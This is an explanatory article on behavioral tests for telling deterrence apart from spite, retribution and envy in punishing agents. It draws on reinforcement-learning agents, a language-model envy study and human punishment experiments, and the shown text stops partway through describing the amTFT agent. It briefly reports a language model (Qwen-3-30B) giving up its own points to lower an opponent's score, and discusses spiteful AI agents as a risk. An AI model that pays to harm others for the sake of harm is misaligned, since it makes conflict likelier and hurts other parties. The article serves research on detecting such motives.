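# Why does a learned agent punish? Behavioral tests that separate deterrence from a taste for harm

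## Motives for punishment and the four tests

Agents that share a resource can often punish one another for taking too much. A simple example is HarvestPatch, a computer game in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), where players move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so a player that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for good, while a group that leaves the last apples can keep harvesting indefinitely. Players can also hit each other with a beam. The shooter loses 1 point for each hit, and the target loses 50.

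Suppose one player strips a patch of apples and a second player shoots the first. The game log records a fine that takes one point from the shooter and fifty from the target. Several motives could explain it. The shooter may expect the target to spare the next patch, or expect other players who saw the beam to spare theirs. It may value the target's loss regardless of what the target did. It may value that loss only because the target broke a rule, or only because the target had more apples. Or it may be collecting a bonus that its designer gave it for hitting players that over-harvest.

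The explanation matters when circumstances change, although it makes no difference for this one shot. If fines stop preventing violations, an agent that fines to prevent them has no reason to continue, but an agent that values the loss itself still does.

### The motives

Punishment needs a definition that, unlike older ones, leaves the motive open. In *Punishment*, a review of the human and animal evidence, Raihani and Bshary (2019) propose defining it by the act alone. On that approach, punishment is an action that lowers another agent's payoff and usually the punisher's own. The classic definition in biology that they start from also requires that the target afterwards behaves better and that the punisher profits from it. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of the rules that groups of AI agents adopt, uses a similar notion of costly punishment between peers, in which an agent can choose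 to give up 1 token to remove 3 from another.

Five motives could lie behind such an act.

- A *deterrence motive* is present when the agent punishes because it expects fewer violations later. The expectation may concern the target or onlookers.
- *Unconditional spite* values other agents' losses whatever they did and however much they have.
- *Retribution* values the loss of an agent because it did wrong, whether or not this prevents anything.
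- *Envy* is a dislike of others having more, which makes lowering a richer agent's payoff rewarding in itself. Economists call it disadvantageous inequity aversion.
- A *built-in reward for enforcing rules* is a payment that the designer attaches to the act of punishing a violator.

Spite, retribution and envy are all forms of *intrinsic harm-seeking*, because in each the punisher values the target's loss apart from its effects. These terms describe the goals that an artificial agent's choices serve, and don't imply that the agent feels anything.

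The labels for these motives are easy to confuse. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which looks for envy in language models, describes a game in which Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. The paper calls the move both spite-driven and envious. Retribution fits as well, because the model had been cooperating until the opponent made an aggressive move. All three motives are compatible with this move, though they would lead to different behavior in other situations.

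The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, uses "spite" for this whole family of motives. Its 2023 report *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". A terminal preference is one held for its own sake. Their examples are a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards perceived wrongdoers, and hostility to a particular group. An agent with such a preference only towards rule-breakers still counts as spiteful, because the definition requires the preference only under some conditions. Macé and colleagues worry that spiteful agents have less reason to avoid conflict, because they count as a gain some of the destruction that would deter other agents.

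Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behavior some of the time, because an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit. They therefore don't recommend training agents never to punish, although that would be simple. Instead, they call for conceptual work on what counts as strong evidence of spite and empirical work on good tests for it. They write in a footnote to their Center on Long-Term Risk report that AIs should punish to deter bad behavior, not because they want to harm the transgressor as such. The tests would have to distinguish these two motives, and seeing an agent punish a single violation gives almost no information about which one it has.

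### How a learner comes to punish

Many of the agents these tests apply to are trained by reinforcement learning. The learner observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more frequent. Later reward also counts. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), each agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards, in which a point is worth less the longer it takes to arrive. Deterrence can enter a policy when a shot loses the agent a point now but leads the target to spare the next patch. The agent gets apples from that patch later, and training credits the shot with some of them.

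The trained agent doesn't need to work out the benefit of punishing when it fires. It may just have a policy of firing after a patch is stripped. Designers can also add an *intrinsic reward*, a term of their own on top of the environment's reward, to build a taste for equality or enforcement into the objective. An experimenter knows what the reward contained for such agents and can check a test against it, but no one can do this for a language model, whose behavior comes from a vast body of text and several rounds of further training.

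From here on, a *probe* is a behavioral test in which an experimenter changes the game and observes whether the agent still gives up reward to punish. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) uses the word in this sense for forcing one trading agent to break a tacit arrangement and recording how the other responds. In research on the insides of neural networks, a probe is a small statistical model that reads information out of a network's internal activity. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used such probes to measure how strongly a language model represented motives such as intent to harm. Those motives belonged to a whistleblower in a story the model was judging, so the probes measured how the model represented a character's motives, not its own reasons for acting.

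### A cost-benefit model

A few symbols are enough to show why ordinary punishment is uninformative and which changes would make it informative. Punishing costs the punisher c and does damage d to the target. Let

- m be the chance that the two meet again with the target aware of the punishment,
- Δ be the drop in the probability that the target violates the rule at that meeting,
- L be what a violation would cost the punisher.

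The *deterrence value* of the punishment, the future loss it is expected to prevent, is m × Δ × L. An agent with only a deterrence motive pays if

c ≤ m × Δ × L.

An agent that only seeks harm has a taste for damage w, the number of its own points it would give up to destroy one point of the target's. It pays if

c ≤ w × d.

Suppose the two players have an even chance of meeting again (m = 0.5), a fine lowers the probability of another violation from 0.6 to 0.2 (Δ = 0.4), and the punisher loses 20 points from each violation. The fine is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 points to the deterrer. If it destroys 10 points and the harm-seeker has w = 0.4, it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to the harm-seeker too. Both agents buy the fine at any price up to 4 points and refuse above that, so varying the price alone would not distinguish them.

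Four other changes do separate them:

| Change to the game | Most a deterrer pays | Most a harm-seeker pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| No later meeting, or the target never learns of the fine (m = 0) | 0 | 4 |
| The target already complies (Δ = 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Later violations cost twice as much (L = 40) | 8 | 4 |
| The fine does twice the damage, more than deterrence needs (d = 20) | 4 | 8 |

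The harm-seeker in the table is unconditionally spiteful, so its w stays constant. A retributive agent has a w above zero only when the target has done wrong, and an envious agent has one only while the target is ahead.

An agent with both kinds of motive punishes if c ≤ (m × Δ × L) + (w × d). With the numbers above, the largest c at which it punishes is 8. If the experimenter sets m to 0 and this limit falls to 4, dividing 4 by the 10 points of damage recovers w = 0.4. The tests can therefore estimate how much of an agent's punishment is harm-seeking, provided that nothing outside the model affects its decision.

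The ratio of the punisher's loss to the target's loss determines how weak a taste for harm an experiment can detect. In HarvestPatch, firing takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the target. A harm-seeker therefore fires if w, the weight it puts on the target's loss relative to its own, is at least 0.02. A deterrer fires if it expects to save a single apple, so nearly any motive is enough. At the 1-to-3 ratio usual in laboratory games, w must be at least a third, and at 1 to 1 the agent must value the target's loss as highly as its own money.

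The punisher must also lose something real by punishing. In the 2017 commons game, the beam removes its target for 25 steps and carries no fine, so the shooter loses only a little time aiming. With the target gone, the shooter may also find more apples for itself, in which case self-interest explains the shot without deterrence or malice. Similarly, Raihani and Bshary describe how a female coral goby benefits immediately from evicting a subordinate that is growing too close to her own size.

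### The four tests

#### The no-future test

When m is 0, a deterrer gains nothing by punishing. An experimenter can set m to 0 with a one-shot game, in which the players know they will not meet again, or with hidden punishment, which lowers the target's payoff without the target learning of it. People punish under both conditions. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) found that both victims and bystanders often used hidden punishment.

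Onlookers can give punishment deterrence value even in a one-shot game, because they may meet the punisher later. Suppose each of two onlookers has a 0.25 chance of meeting the punisher, seeing the fine lowers their chance of a violation by 0.2, and a violation would lose the punisher 20 points. Each onlooker then adds 1 point to the deterrence value, so a one-shot game before an audience is not a no-future test. Reputation is a further reason to punish in public. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents playing human participants punished a selfish player in 64.8% of cases when others could observe the decision and in 48.9% when no one could. The paper attributes the gap of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation. An experimenter who hides punishment and sees it fall by that much has therefore not measured a deterrence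 motive. The punishment that continues unobserved, in about half of cases, is more informative, but explanations other than malice still need to be ruled out.

The most likely such explanation is habit. An agent trained only on repeated games may punish in a one-shot game because it never learned the difference, and it could not have learned it if its observations do not mark the last round. Raihani and Bshary discuss a similar idea about people, the "mismatch" hypothesis that participants bring to the laboratory a psychology that does not fit anonymous single encounters. They answer that in several experiments people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. These participants had noticed that the game was ending, and deterrence predicts that they would then punish less. The equivalent check for a learned agent is whether its other behavior changes as the last round approaches.

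#### The complier test

A complier has followed the rule or contributed its share, so a punisher has nothing to correct. Δ is 0, or below 0 if an undeserved fine provokes the complier into breaking the rule. An agent that gives up some of its own payoff to punish a complier shows about the strongest sign of unconditional spite that a single act can give.

It is still not proof. The complier may be richer than the punisher, in which case envy could explain the punishment. The punisher may also apply a different rule from the experimenter's, or act partly at random. Raihani and Bshary report that people in some societies punish cooperators almost as often as defectors. They favor a competitive explanation, in which a fine that costs the punisher less than it costs the target improves the punisher's relative position whatever the target did. Among other evidence, they note that punishment of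 cooperators nearly disappears when a fine costs both sides the same amount and so cannot change anyone's relative position. Later evidence is less clear, as the study at the end of this section shows.

Conversely, if an agent leaves compliers alone, that is weak evidence about its motive. It may punish violators to deter them or because it enjoys hurting them, since a retributive agent would also spare compliers.

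#### The indifference test

In this test, the experimenter varies how much good a punishment would do and observes whether the agent's spending on punishment changes with it. Doubling L raises the most a deterrer will pay from 4 to 8 but leaves the harm-seeker's limit at 4, so only the deterrer will buy a fine that costs 6. This is the only test in which a deterrence motive predicts more punishment than harm-seeking does. It is useful for testing an agent that rarely punishes, because an agent that does nothing in the other tests might be either a deterrer or inert.

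Δ can vary too. If the target is a fixed program that will violate the rule next time whether or not it is punished, a deterrer that knows this won't punish. People seem to give such facts little weight. Raihani and Bshary cite a study in which participants judging written cases took little account of how likely the offender was to reoffend. The Center on Long-Term Risk report quotes a review of research on revenge in which people setting a penalty focused more on whether it matched the offense than on whether it would prevent another.

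That last finding points to a confound in the design. Making later violations more harmful often makes the past violation look worse too, so a retributive agent would also give up more to punish it. The test has to change the future stakes while keeping the past offense the same.

#### The excess test

The *enforcement minimum* is the smallest punishment that makes a violation unprofitable. If a violator gains 8 points and expects punishment four times in five, the minimum is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points of damage. Beyond 10, Δ stops rising. Suppose the punisher chooses how much damage to inflict and spends 0.3 points per point of damage. The deterrer spends 3 points to inflict 10 points of damage. The harm-seeker gets 0.4 points from each point of damage, which is more than the 0.3 it spends, so it inflicts as much as the experiment allows.

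In practice, the minimum punishment needed to deter is hard to know. A careful deterrer that is unsure whether the violator gains 8 or 12 needs 15 points of damage to be safe, which looks excessive to anyone who knows the true figure is 8. Training can also produce excessive punishment in an agent with no taste for harm. Macé and colleagues give the example of a grim trigger, a policy that answers one violation by withdrawing cooperation for good. If the threat works, no one violates, so the agent never carries out the punishment during training, and training never reduces its severity.

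Koulouris and Campajola jointly trained pairs of agents to sell the same asset over ten rounds. Fast selling by either agent lowers the price for both, and each agent's reward is its own proceeds. The pairs learned to sell slowly, which benefits both agents. The researchers then froze the policies and forced one agent to open with a trade that would have been profitable against a passive partner. The other agent responded by selling faster in rounds two to five. In all 10,000 paired trials, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the forced trade, so the punishment met the enforcement minimum for that deviation. On average, the punisher earned about as much as it would have by ignoring the offense.

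Koulouris and Campajola also sampled other selling plans close to the one the punisher followed, and found some that would have earned the punisher more while hurting the deviator less. An agent with a taste for harm would give up profit to do more damage, but this agent's reward had no term for the other agent's losses. The milder plans may have been too weak to deter, in which case the extra damage was necessary for deterrence. But the policies were frozen and no history passed between episodes, so the punishment could not discourage deviation in later episodes. If it deterred anything beyond the current ten rounds, it did so during training. An observer who did not know the reward could easily have concluded that the agent had a taste for harm.

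### Where the predictions coincide

The table shows, for each motive, the result expected from an agent that knows the rules of the game and acts on that motive alone. The last column marks the motives that can produce the same results.

| Motive | No-future test: does it still pay? | Complier test: does it pay? | Indifference test: does it pay more when L doubles? | Excess test: does it pay past the enforcement minimum? | Same results as |
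|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No | No | Yes | No | No other motive listed |
| Unconditional spite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Envy, if every target is much richer |
| Retribution | Yes | No | No | Only if the wrong seems to deserve it | Built-in reward; envy, if only violators are richer |
| Envy | Yes, if the target is richer | Yes, if the complier is richer | No | Yes, until the gap closes | Spite or retribution, depending on who is richer |
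| Built-in reward for enforcing rules | Yes | No | No | Only if the reward grows with the damage | Retribution |

No other motive produces the same results as deterrence across all four tests, but retribution and a built-in reward produce the same result on the complier test. If an experimenter runs only that test and the agent doesn't punish compliers, these three motives remain possible.

Envy is directed at whoever is richer. Breaking a rule usually leaves the violator better off than the other players, so a fine can satisfy both envy and retribution. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated the two motives by letting one player steal from another under different starting endowments. The victim lost the same amount each time, but the thief finished behind, level or ahead. Victims punished only when the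 thief finished ahead. If the experiment had not varied the starting endowments, this punishment would have looked like a clear case of revenge.

Retribution and a built-in reward for enforcement are the hardest two motives to distinguish. An agent that receives a bonus for each violator it hits will punish in one-shot games, spare compliers, and ignore future stakes, just as a retributive agent would. It would help to add a variation outside the four tests, in which the agent can fire a beam that registers as a hit but takes nothing from the target. The bonus gives the agent a reason to fire this beam, but retribution does not. If the bonus scales with the damage, this variation also fails to separate the two motives, and it is doubtful that they differ in anything but origin.

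In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) used a larger version of this table to study 2,010 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played six one-shot games. In most, another player could steal 20 pence from the participant, who could pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the other player's money. The games varied the starting endowments, the price of the fine, whether the victim was a third person, and whether a computer decided on the theft. For each game, participants stated what they would do after a theft and after no theft, which gave twelve decisions in all. Each of nine strategies predicted a different pattern of decisions.

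About 59% of participants matched a pattern exactly, most of them by never punishing. Among those who punished, 129 matched the pattern for avoiding being worse off and 136 the one for making everyone more equal, compared with 15 for deterrence and 11 for revenge. These counts are not fully comparable, because one fine in twelve decisions is enough to match the pattern for avoiding being worse off, while revenge takes five. No one punished only the innocent, but some participants fined players who had stolen nothing. They did so no less often when the fine cost them as much as it cost the target, which counts against the competitive explanation that Raihani and Bshary favor.

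The twelve decisions separate some motives much better than others. Deterrence and revenge differ in only one decision, where a computer chose the theft. Claessens and colleagues expect players motivated by revenge to punish there and players motivated by deterrence not to. They treat revenge as a response to harm, whereas retribution in the stricter sense is a response to wrongdoing, whoever the victim is. A retributive player would not punish the theft chosen by the computer, since the other player did no wrong, but would fine a player who stole from a third person, which the deterrence pattern does not include. Retribution therefore predicts the same twelve decisions as the study's norm-enforcing strategy, which punishes to encourage later compliance, so the 24 participants who fitted that pattern could have had either motive. The games were also all one-shot, so a player who calculates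 the benefit of deterrence would pay nothing to punish in any of them. Any such people in the sample are among the 873 who never punished, along with everyone who dislikes fining others or would rather keep the 10 pence.

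## Hidden punishment in a human trust game

People may punish to deter even in a one-shot game. Someone fined for cheating in a laboratory game may treat the next stranger better, and some people may pay for that even though they will never meet the cheat again. Crockett and colleagues raised this objection to earlier experiments on costly punishment, in which the target always learned of the fine. Brain imaging had not ruled out this motive either, because the reward-related regions that punishing activates also respond when people anticipate a distant benefit, such as better behavior in future. Crockett and colleagues therefore let people impose a fine that the target would never hear about.

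### The game

Each game has three anonymous players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander start with 5 Swiss francs (CHF 5) each and can entrust the money to the trustee. The experimenters multiply the entrusted money by a whole number from 2 to 6. The punisher and the bystander then each get back 0, 25 or 50 percent of their own multiplied money. Finally, the punisher receives another CHF 5 and can spend any part of it to lower the trustee's payoff. Each CHF 0.10 spent removes CHF 0.20.

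At that price, someone who punishes only for the sake of the trustee's loss needs a taste for damage w of at least 0.5.

The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. Each played 54 one-shot games, with different people in the other two roles every time. The experimenters had collected the trustees' and bystanders' decisions in advance, so every punisher faced the same set of games and the experiment involved no deception. At the end they drew one of the 54 games at random and paid everyone according to it. The games varied four things:

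- *Open or hidden punishment.* After an open game, a letter told the trustee whether the punisher had imposed a fine and how large it was. After a hidden game the trustee lost the money but received no such letter.
- *Victim or bystander.* In some games the trustee decided how much to return to the punisher, and in others how much to return to the bystander. A computer set the remaining return.
- *The size of the return.* Sending back nothing to someone who trusted you breaks a widely shared norm, while sending back half does not.
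- *Who chose.* In a further set of games, the computer set both returns and the trustee decided nothing.

All three players were present whether or not the punisher was the victim. Earlier studies had compared victims in two-player games with onlookers in three-player games, so they could not separate the effect of being the victim from the effect of having an audience.

Hidden punishment only works as a test if the trustee can't deduce the fine from the final payment. The trustees did not know the multiplier or the return that the computer had set. Suppose the multiplier is 4 and both players entrust their CHF 5, so that the trustee holds 40. The trustee returns nothing to the punisher, the computer returns 10 to the bystander, and 30 remain. A punisher who spends the full CHF 5 reduces this to 20. The trustee would also have had 20 with a multiplier of 2, no return from the computer and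 no fine. For the study of motives, the punishers' beliefs matter more than what the trustees could work out. Every punisher had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment before starting.

All the games were one-shot, so even a fine the trustee knew about could not protect the punisher's own later earnings. It could only benefit strangers the trustee might meet afterwards, and hiding the fine removes that benefit too.

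### Results

The table gives the main contrasts as Cohen's d, a measure of effect size where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large. The first number in each cell is for whether people punished at all, and the second is for how much they spent.

| Contrast | Punisher was the victim | Punisher was a bystander to the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open punishment: low returns against high ones | 1.08 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
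| Hidden punishment: low returns against high ones | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.47 |
| Open against hidden punishment | 0.71 / 0.68 (gap widest at a return of 0) | 0.46 / 0.66 (across all returns) |
| Hidden punishment: trustee's choice against computer's | 0.53 / 0.61 (gap widest at a return of 0) | 0.52 / 0.51 (only at a return of 0) |

People still punished unfair returns when the trustee would never know. The amount that bystanders spent on hidden punishment is the least certain of these results, as it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Open punishment was more frequent and larger, so the punishers understood the difference and cared about it. That makes habit a less likely explanation for the hidden fines, although a habit that is weaker when the target is unaware remains possible.

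Hidden punishment alone can't establish retribution, because envy or spite could also explain fining a trustee who returns nothing and so ends up with more money. The games in which the computer chose the return separate these motives from retribution, because the payoffs and the cost of the fine are the same but the trustee has done nothing wrong. Envy and unconditional spite predict the same hidden punishment whoever chose the return, while retribution predicts more when the trustee chose it.

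As retribution predicts, victims spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen the return than when the computer had set an equal one (d = 0.63). The difference was clearest when the return was 0, and bystanders showed it only then. Crockett and colleagues conclude that motives based on payoffs cannot completely explain hidden punishment, so envy or spite may still explain some of it. The comparison measures how much intention adds to any punishment those motives would produce.

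Victims spent more than bystanders on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return 0 (d = 0.52), but about the same when the computer had set that return. Suffering the loss oneself seems to strengthen the wish to see the wrongdoer punished. It can't fully explain that wish, since bystanders had it too without having suffered the loss.

A few punishers fined trustees who had returned half. They spent as much on hidden fines as on open ones, and Crockett and colleagues suggest that these punishers simply wanted to harm fair players. This comparison in effect combines the complier test with the no-future test. There were too few such cases for further analysis, and the researchers propose repeating the study in populations where people punish cooperators more often.

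Evolution might explain why people have a taste for hidden punishment. Crockett and colleagues point out that in most models of how punishment evolved, fines make non-cooperators less successful, so fewer of them appear in later generations. This works even if no one learns a lesson and the target never notices the fine. A disposition to punish could therefore have spread because of its effects on cooperation, yet lead a person to punish without thinking about those effects.

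### What the punishers said about their motives

After the games, the punishers rated how much various considerations had motivated them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.06 for deterrence and 1.75 for retribution. Crockett and colleagues then compared each punisher's ratings with their choices. The behavioral measure of deterrence was how much more the person spent on open than on hidden punishment of zero returns. The measure of retribution was how much more the person spent on hidden punishment when the trustee, rather than the computer, had chosen the zero return.

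Stated deterrence motives correlated reasonably well with the first measure (0.417). Stated retributive motives did not correlate with the second (0.017) or with any other aspect of punishment, so asking people about their motives would have identified the retributive punishers no better than chance.

Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into why they punish, or may be reluctant to admit to a motive that sounds vindictive. The data are consistent with both. Participants also rated retribution so low that their ratings may have varied too little to correlate with anything. The reported p-values (0.004 and 0.913) correspond to correlations across about 45 people, not 111, presumably because the analysis left out those who did not punish. With so few people, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship between stated and actual retribution. The difference between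 the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.05).

So the result is better evidence against relying on self-reports than for any theory of self-deception. The same caution applies to people who said they wanted to deter. They did spend more when the target would find out, but so would people who wanted the target to find out for some other reason and described it as deterrence.

### The wish to be understood

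Crockett and colleagues name one such reason. A letter announcing a fine may hurt the trustee's feelings, and a retributive punisher may value that hurt as well as the lost money. In that case, some of the gap between open and hidden punishment is also due to retribution, which the study therefore underestimates.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, propose another motive: punishers want the wrongdoer to understand why they were punished, even if this changes nothing afterwards. They object that an open fine in the trust game satisfies both the wish to cause suffering and the wish to be understood. Their own experiment separates the two wishes by making people give up some punishment to send a message.

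The experiment paired strangers online to complete 50 small tasks, each of which involved moving on-screen sliders to set positions. Each partner received $1.50 however they split the work. One partner chose the split but could keep only 10 tasks or 5. The other, the recipient, did not know the choice was limited, so all 805 recipients in the analysis had apparent grounds for complaint. The recipients then learned that both partners would get a surprise bonus of $1. At no cost to themselves, they could leave the other person's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents. Only the 50-cent cut ever came with a message, and its content differed between four groups of about 200 people.

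| Message sent with the 50-cent cut | Recipients who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

Adding the reason led some people who would otherwise have punished more severely to choose the milder punishment. In a regression across the groups, it raised the share choosing the 50-cent cut by 15 percentage points and lowered the share choosing the 90-cent cut by 17, with no clear change in the number who did not punish. These recipients did 40 cents less damage so that the other person would know the reason for it. Someone who cares only about the size of the target's loss would not do this.

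The wish to hurt the target's feelings does not explain it well. Telling the target about the cut without giving a reason raised the share from 20% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Recipients also expected all three messages to make the other person feel about equally bad, but preferred those that gave a reason.

Deterrence explains a little more of the effect. Molnar and colleagues asked the recipients whether each option would lead the partner to treat others better in future. Those who thought the 50-cent cut would do so chose it more often. Controlling for this expectation reduced the effect of giving a reason from 15 points to 12.4, so about five sixths of it remained. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the recipients answered after they had chosen, perhaps in a way that justified the choice, and because controlling for a rough measure of a motive removes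 only part of that motive's influence. A more convincing test would keep the message the same and vary whether the partner will ever make such a decision again.

The experiment also doesn't show that people would pay for an explanation, since all the options were free. Molnar and colleagues report very little evidence of "pure retributive preferences", which seems to contradict the trust-game result mostly because they define retribution as wanting the wrongdoer to *feel* the punishment. In the group without messages, 63% of recipients still reduced a bonus whose original size the other person never learned. Molnar and colleagues attribute this to a wish for a fair division, but without a condition in which a computer split the work, the experiment can't distinguish that wish from retribution as defined here. The experiment casts doubt on what the open-minus-hidden gap measures, but not on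 the difference in punishment between the trustee's choices and the computer's.

An earlier experiment on revenge, described by the British Psychological Society, gives some support to the idea that people who punish want to be understood. Students who had taken revenge tended to be more satisfied if they then got a message suggesting that the other person realized they had done wrong. In the same experiment, students were as satisfied when the other person lost money by chance as when the students took it themselves, so being the one who punishes may matter less than one would expect.

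However, people who feel satisfied after punishing did not necessarily punish for that reason. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* tests whether people punish more when they know they will learn how the target reacted. Participants in groups of four received €4 each and could contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Each player could then pay to reduce the others' earnings, at €1 for every €4 removed. Some groups knew in advance that they would see how much the other players regretted their contributions and what those players would contribute in a similar game. The remaining groups knew they would not see this information.

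Among the 203 participants who had understood the game, the prospect of this feedback had no detectable effect on spending on punishment (standardized coefficient −0.035, p = 0.595). Participants who had contributed more than the rest of their group tended to punish more (0.357). Participants contributed almost three quarters of their money on average and about 70% of them punished no one, so the study had little punishment to analyze. The announcement may also have reminded people that their fine might achieve nothing.

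This null result counts against a desire to see the message received, or at least against one strong enough to change how much people spend. It doesn't count against deterrence, because players in both conditions saw how much the others had deducted from their payoffs, so a fine could reform them equally well in either. The feedback only told the punisher whether it had, and a person who punishes to deter doesn't need to see it work, particularly in a game that is already over. The result also doesn't rule out the wish that Molnar and colleagues describe, because their recipients gave up some of the damage they could have done in order to send an explanation, even though they never found out whether the other person had understood it.

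The open-minus-hidden gap therefore measures how much people value the target knowing about the punishment. Deterrence is one possible reason, but the trust game can't show how much it contributes. The same problem would arise with an artificial agent that had learned, perhaps from human writing about justice, to prefer that punishments come with explanations.

### Destroying money when no one has done wrong

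Unconditional spite should appear even when there is no offense to punish. Economists have looked for it with money-burning games, in which people can destroy one another's earnings without gaining anything. These games provide a human baseline for spite, but the best-known results overstate it because most versions gave players another reason to destroy earnings.

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the original version, in which 116 people in groups of four earned money by betting. Two players in each group received extra money only because of their place in the alphabet, and everyone knew it. Players could then burn each other's money at a price of between 2 and 25 pence per pound. Of the players, 62.5% did so, and on average a player lost 48.7% of their money. Price had surprisingly little influence. The amount burned did not clearly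 fall until the price reached 25 pence, and even then the number of people who burned money did not fall.

Much of this burning had motives other than unconditional spite. Players without the extra money aimed mainly at those who had it, and burned undeserved gifts more readily than winnings from bets, as both envy and a sense of unfairness would predict. Players who had received gifts expected to lose them, and one wrote in a questionnaire that he had burned the others' money first for that reason. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this last motive by carrying out only one player's decisions, drawn at random after everyone had chosen. A player whose decisions counted had nothing to retaliate against, because no one else's were carried out. Almost half of the players still burned money, and about 23% of the other players' earnings disappeared.

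Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also removed the unfair gifts. They paid 40 students in Tilburg to evaluate magazine advertisements. The students worked in fixed, anonymous pairs, and after each round either partner could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay for free. In one treatment, the victim could see exactly what the partner had done. In the other, each player also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so a partner's destruction was hard to detect. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when it was visible and in 39.4% when the random losses concealed it.

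Concealment therefore increased harm in the Tilburg experiment but reduced it in the trust game, because only the Tilburg students could retaliate. They played eight or ten rounds in pairs, and a student who saw that the partner had destroyed money could destroy some in return. Hiding the act removed the fear of retaliation. In the trust game the trustee never got a turn to retaliate, so hiding the fine removed only the trustee's knowledge of it. An experimenter who uses hidden punishment to test for a deterrence motive has to make retaliation impossible in the open condition too. Otherwise a harm-seeker that fears retaliation will punish more when punishment is hidden, a deterrer will punish less, and the two effects may cancel out in a mixed group.

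Concealment probably removes more than the fear of retaliation. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a one-shot game in which people could pay to destroy another player's money and retaliation was impossible. Significantly more people did so when there was a chance that the money would vanish anyway. People seem to find harm easier to excuse when bad luck could have done the same. If not having to face the target's reaction has a similar effect, some people in the trust game may have felt freer to punish in secret, and the open-minus-hidden gap would understate how much they valued the target knowing about the punishment.

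Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. They acknowledge that some students may have wanted to come out ahead of their partners, or to strike before their partners did. Envy looks less likely, because students assigned less paid work, who could expect to end up poorer than their partners, did not destroy noticeably more. But the sample was small. Destruction was also free (c = 0), so any w above zero is enough to motivate it, and the 39.4% does not show how much anyone would have paid.

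A more recent experiment supplies a better baseline. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) asked 491 people in Britain to judge others who had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in a grid. Each participant had 40 pence to spend, and every penny spent destroyed 5 pence of the bonus. Some of the targets had been able to get the answers from a language model. Participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had done so on all five tasks, and the figure rose steadily with the number of tasks on which a target had used the model. The experimenters designed the game to bring out resentment of undeserved gains, and none of the targets had broken a rule, since the experiment had offered them the model. The 36% therefore reflects people's ideas of what others deserve more than it reflects spite.

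The comparison group is more useful here because its members could not retaliate and participants had no complaint against them. They had no access to a language model and had earned their bonus by counting. Participants still destroyed about 10% of this bonus on average, although at least half destroyed nothing. Each penny spent destroyed five, so anyone who did this out of spite alone must have had a w of at least 0.2. Some participants may have been envious when they compared the £1 bonus with their own 40 pence, although the targets earned less in total once fixed fees are included. Some may also have been confused, as participants answered only about three quarters of the comprehension questions correctly.

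## A learner that calculates how much punishment is enough

Crockett and colleagues could only infer why people paid for hidden fines. The designers of an artificial agent can program the purpose of its punishment, and anyone can then check whether its behavior reveals that purpose. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes an agent whose punishment is meant purely to deter. The agent estimates how much its partner gained by cheating, makes the partner lose more than that, and then cooperates again.

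The agent extends tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both do well if they cooperate, but each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it answers a defection by defecting in the next round.

In richer games, no single move counts as defecting. In Coins, one of the two games in the paper, two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins in two colors appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving those coins alone for the whole game. Ordinary training rarely produces this restraint. Even in a simple repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that learners reliably cooperated only when defecting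 was no longer profitable. They therefore built the cooperative behavior and the punishment separately, and called the result approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

### How the agent works

1. *Training.* The agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. When each copy's reward is its own score, training produces a defecting policy that grabs every coin. When each copy's reward is the sum of both scores, training produces a cooperative policy that takes only coins of its own color.

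2. *Measuring the gain.* In the real game the agent starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, the agent simulates what follows many times. Half the simulations start from the partner's actual move a and half from the recommended move a\*, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the debit:

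   debit = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a\*)

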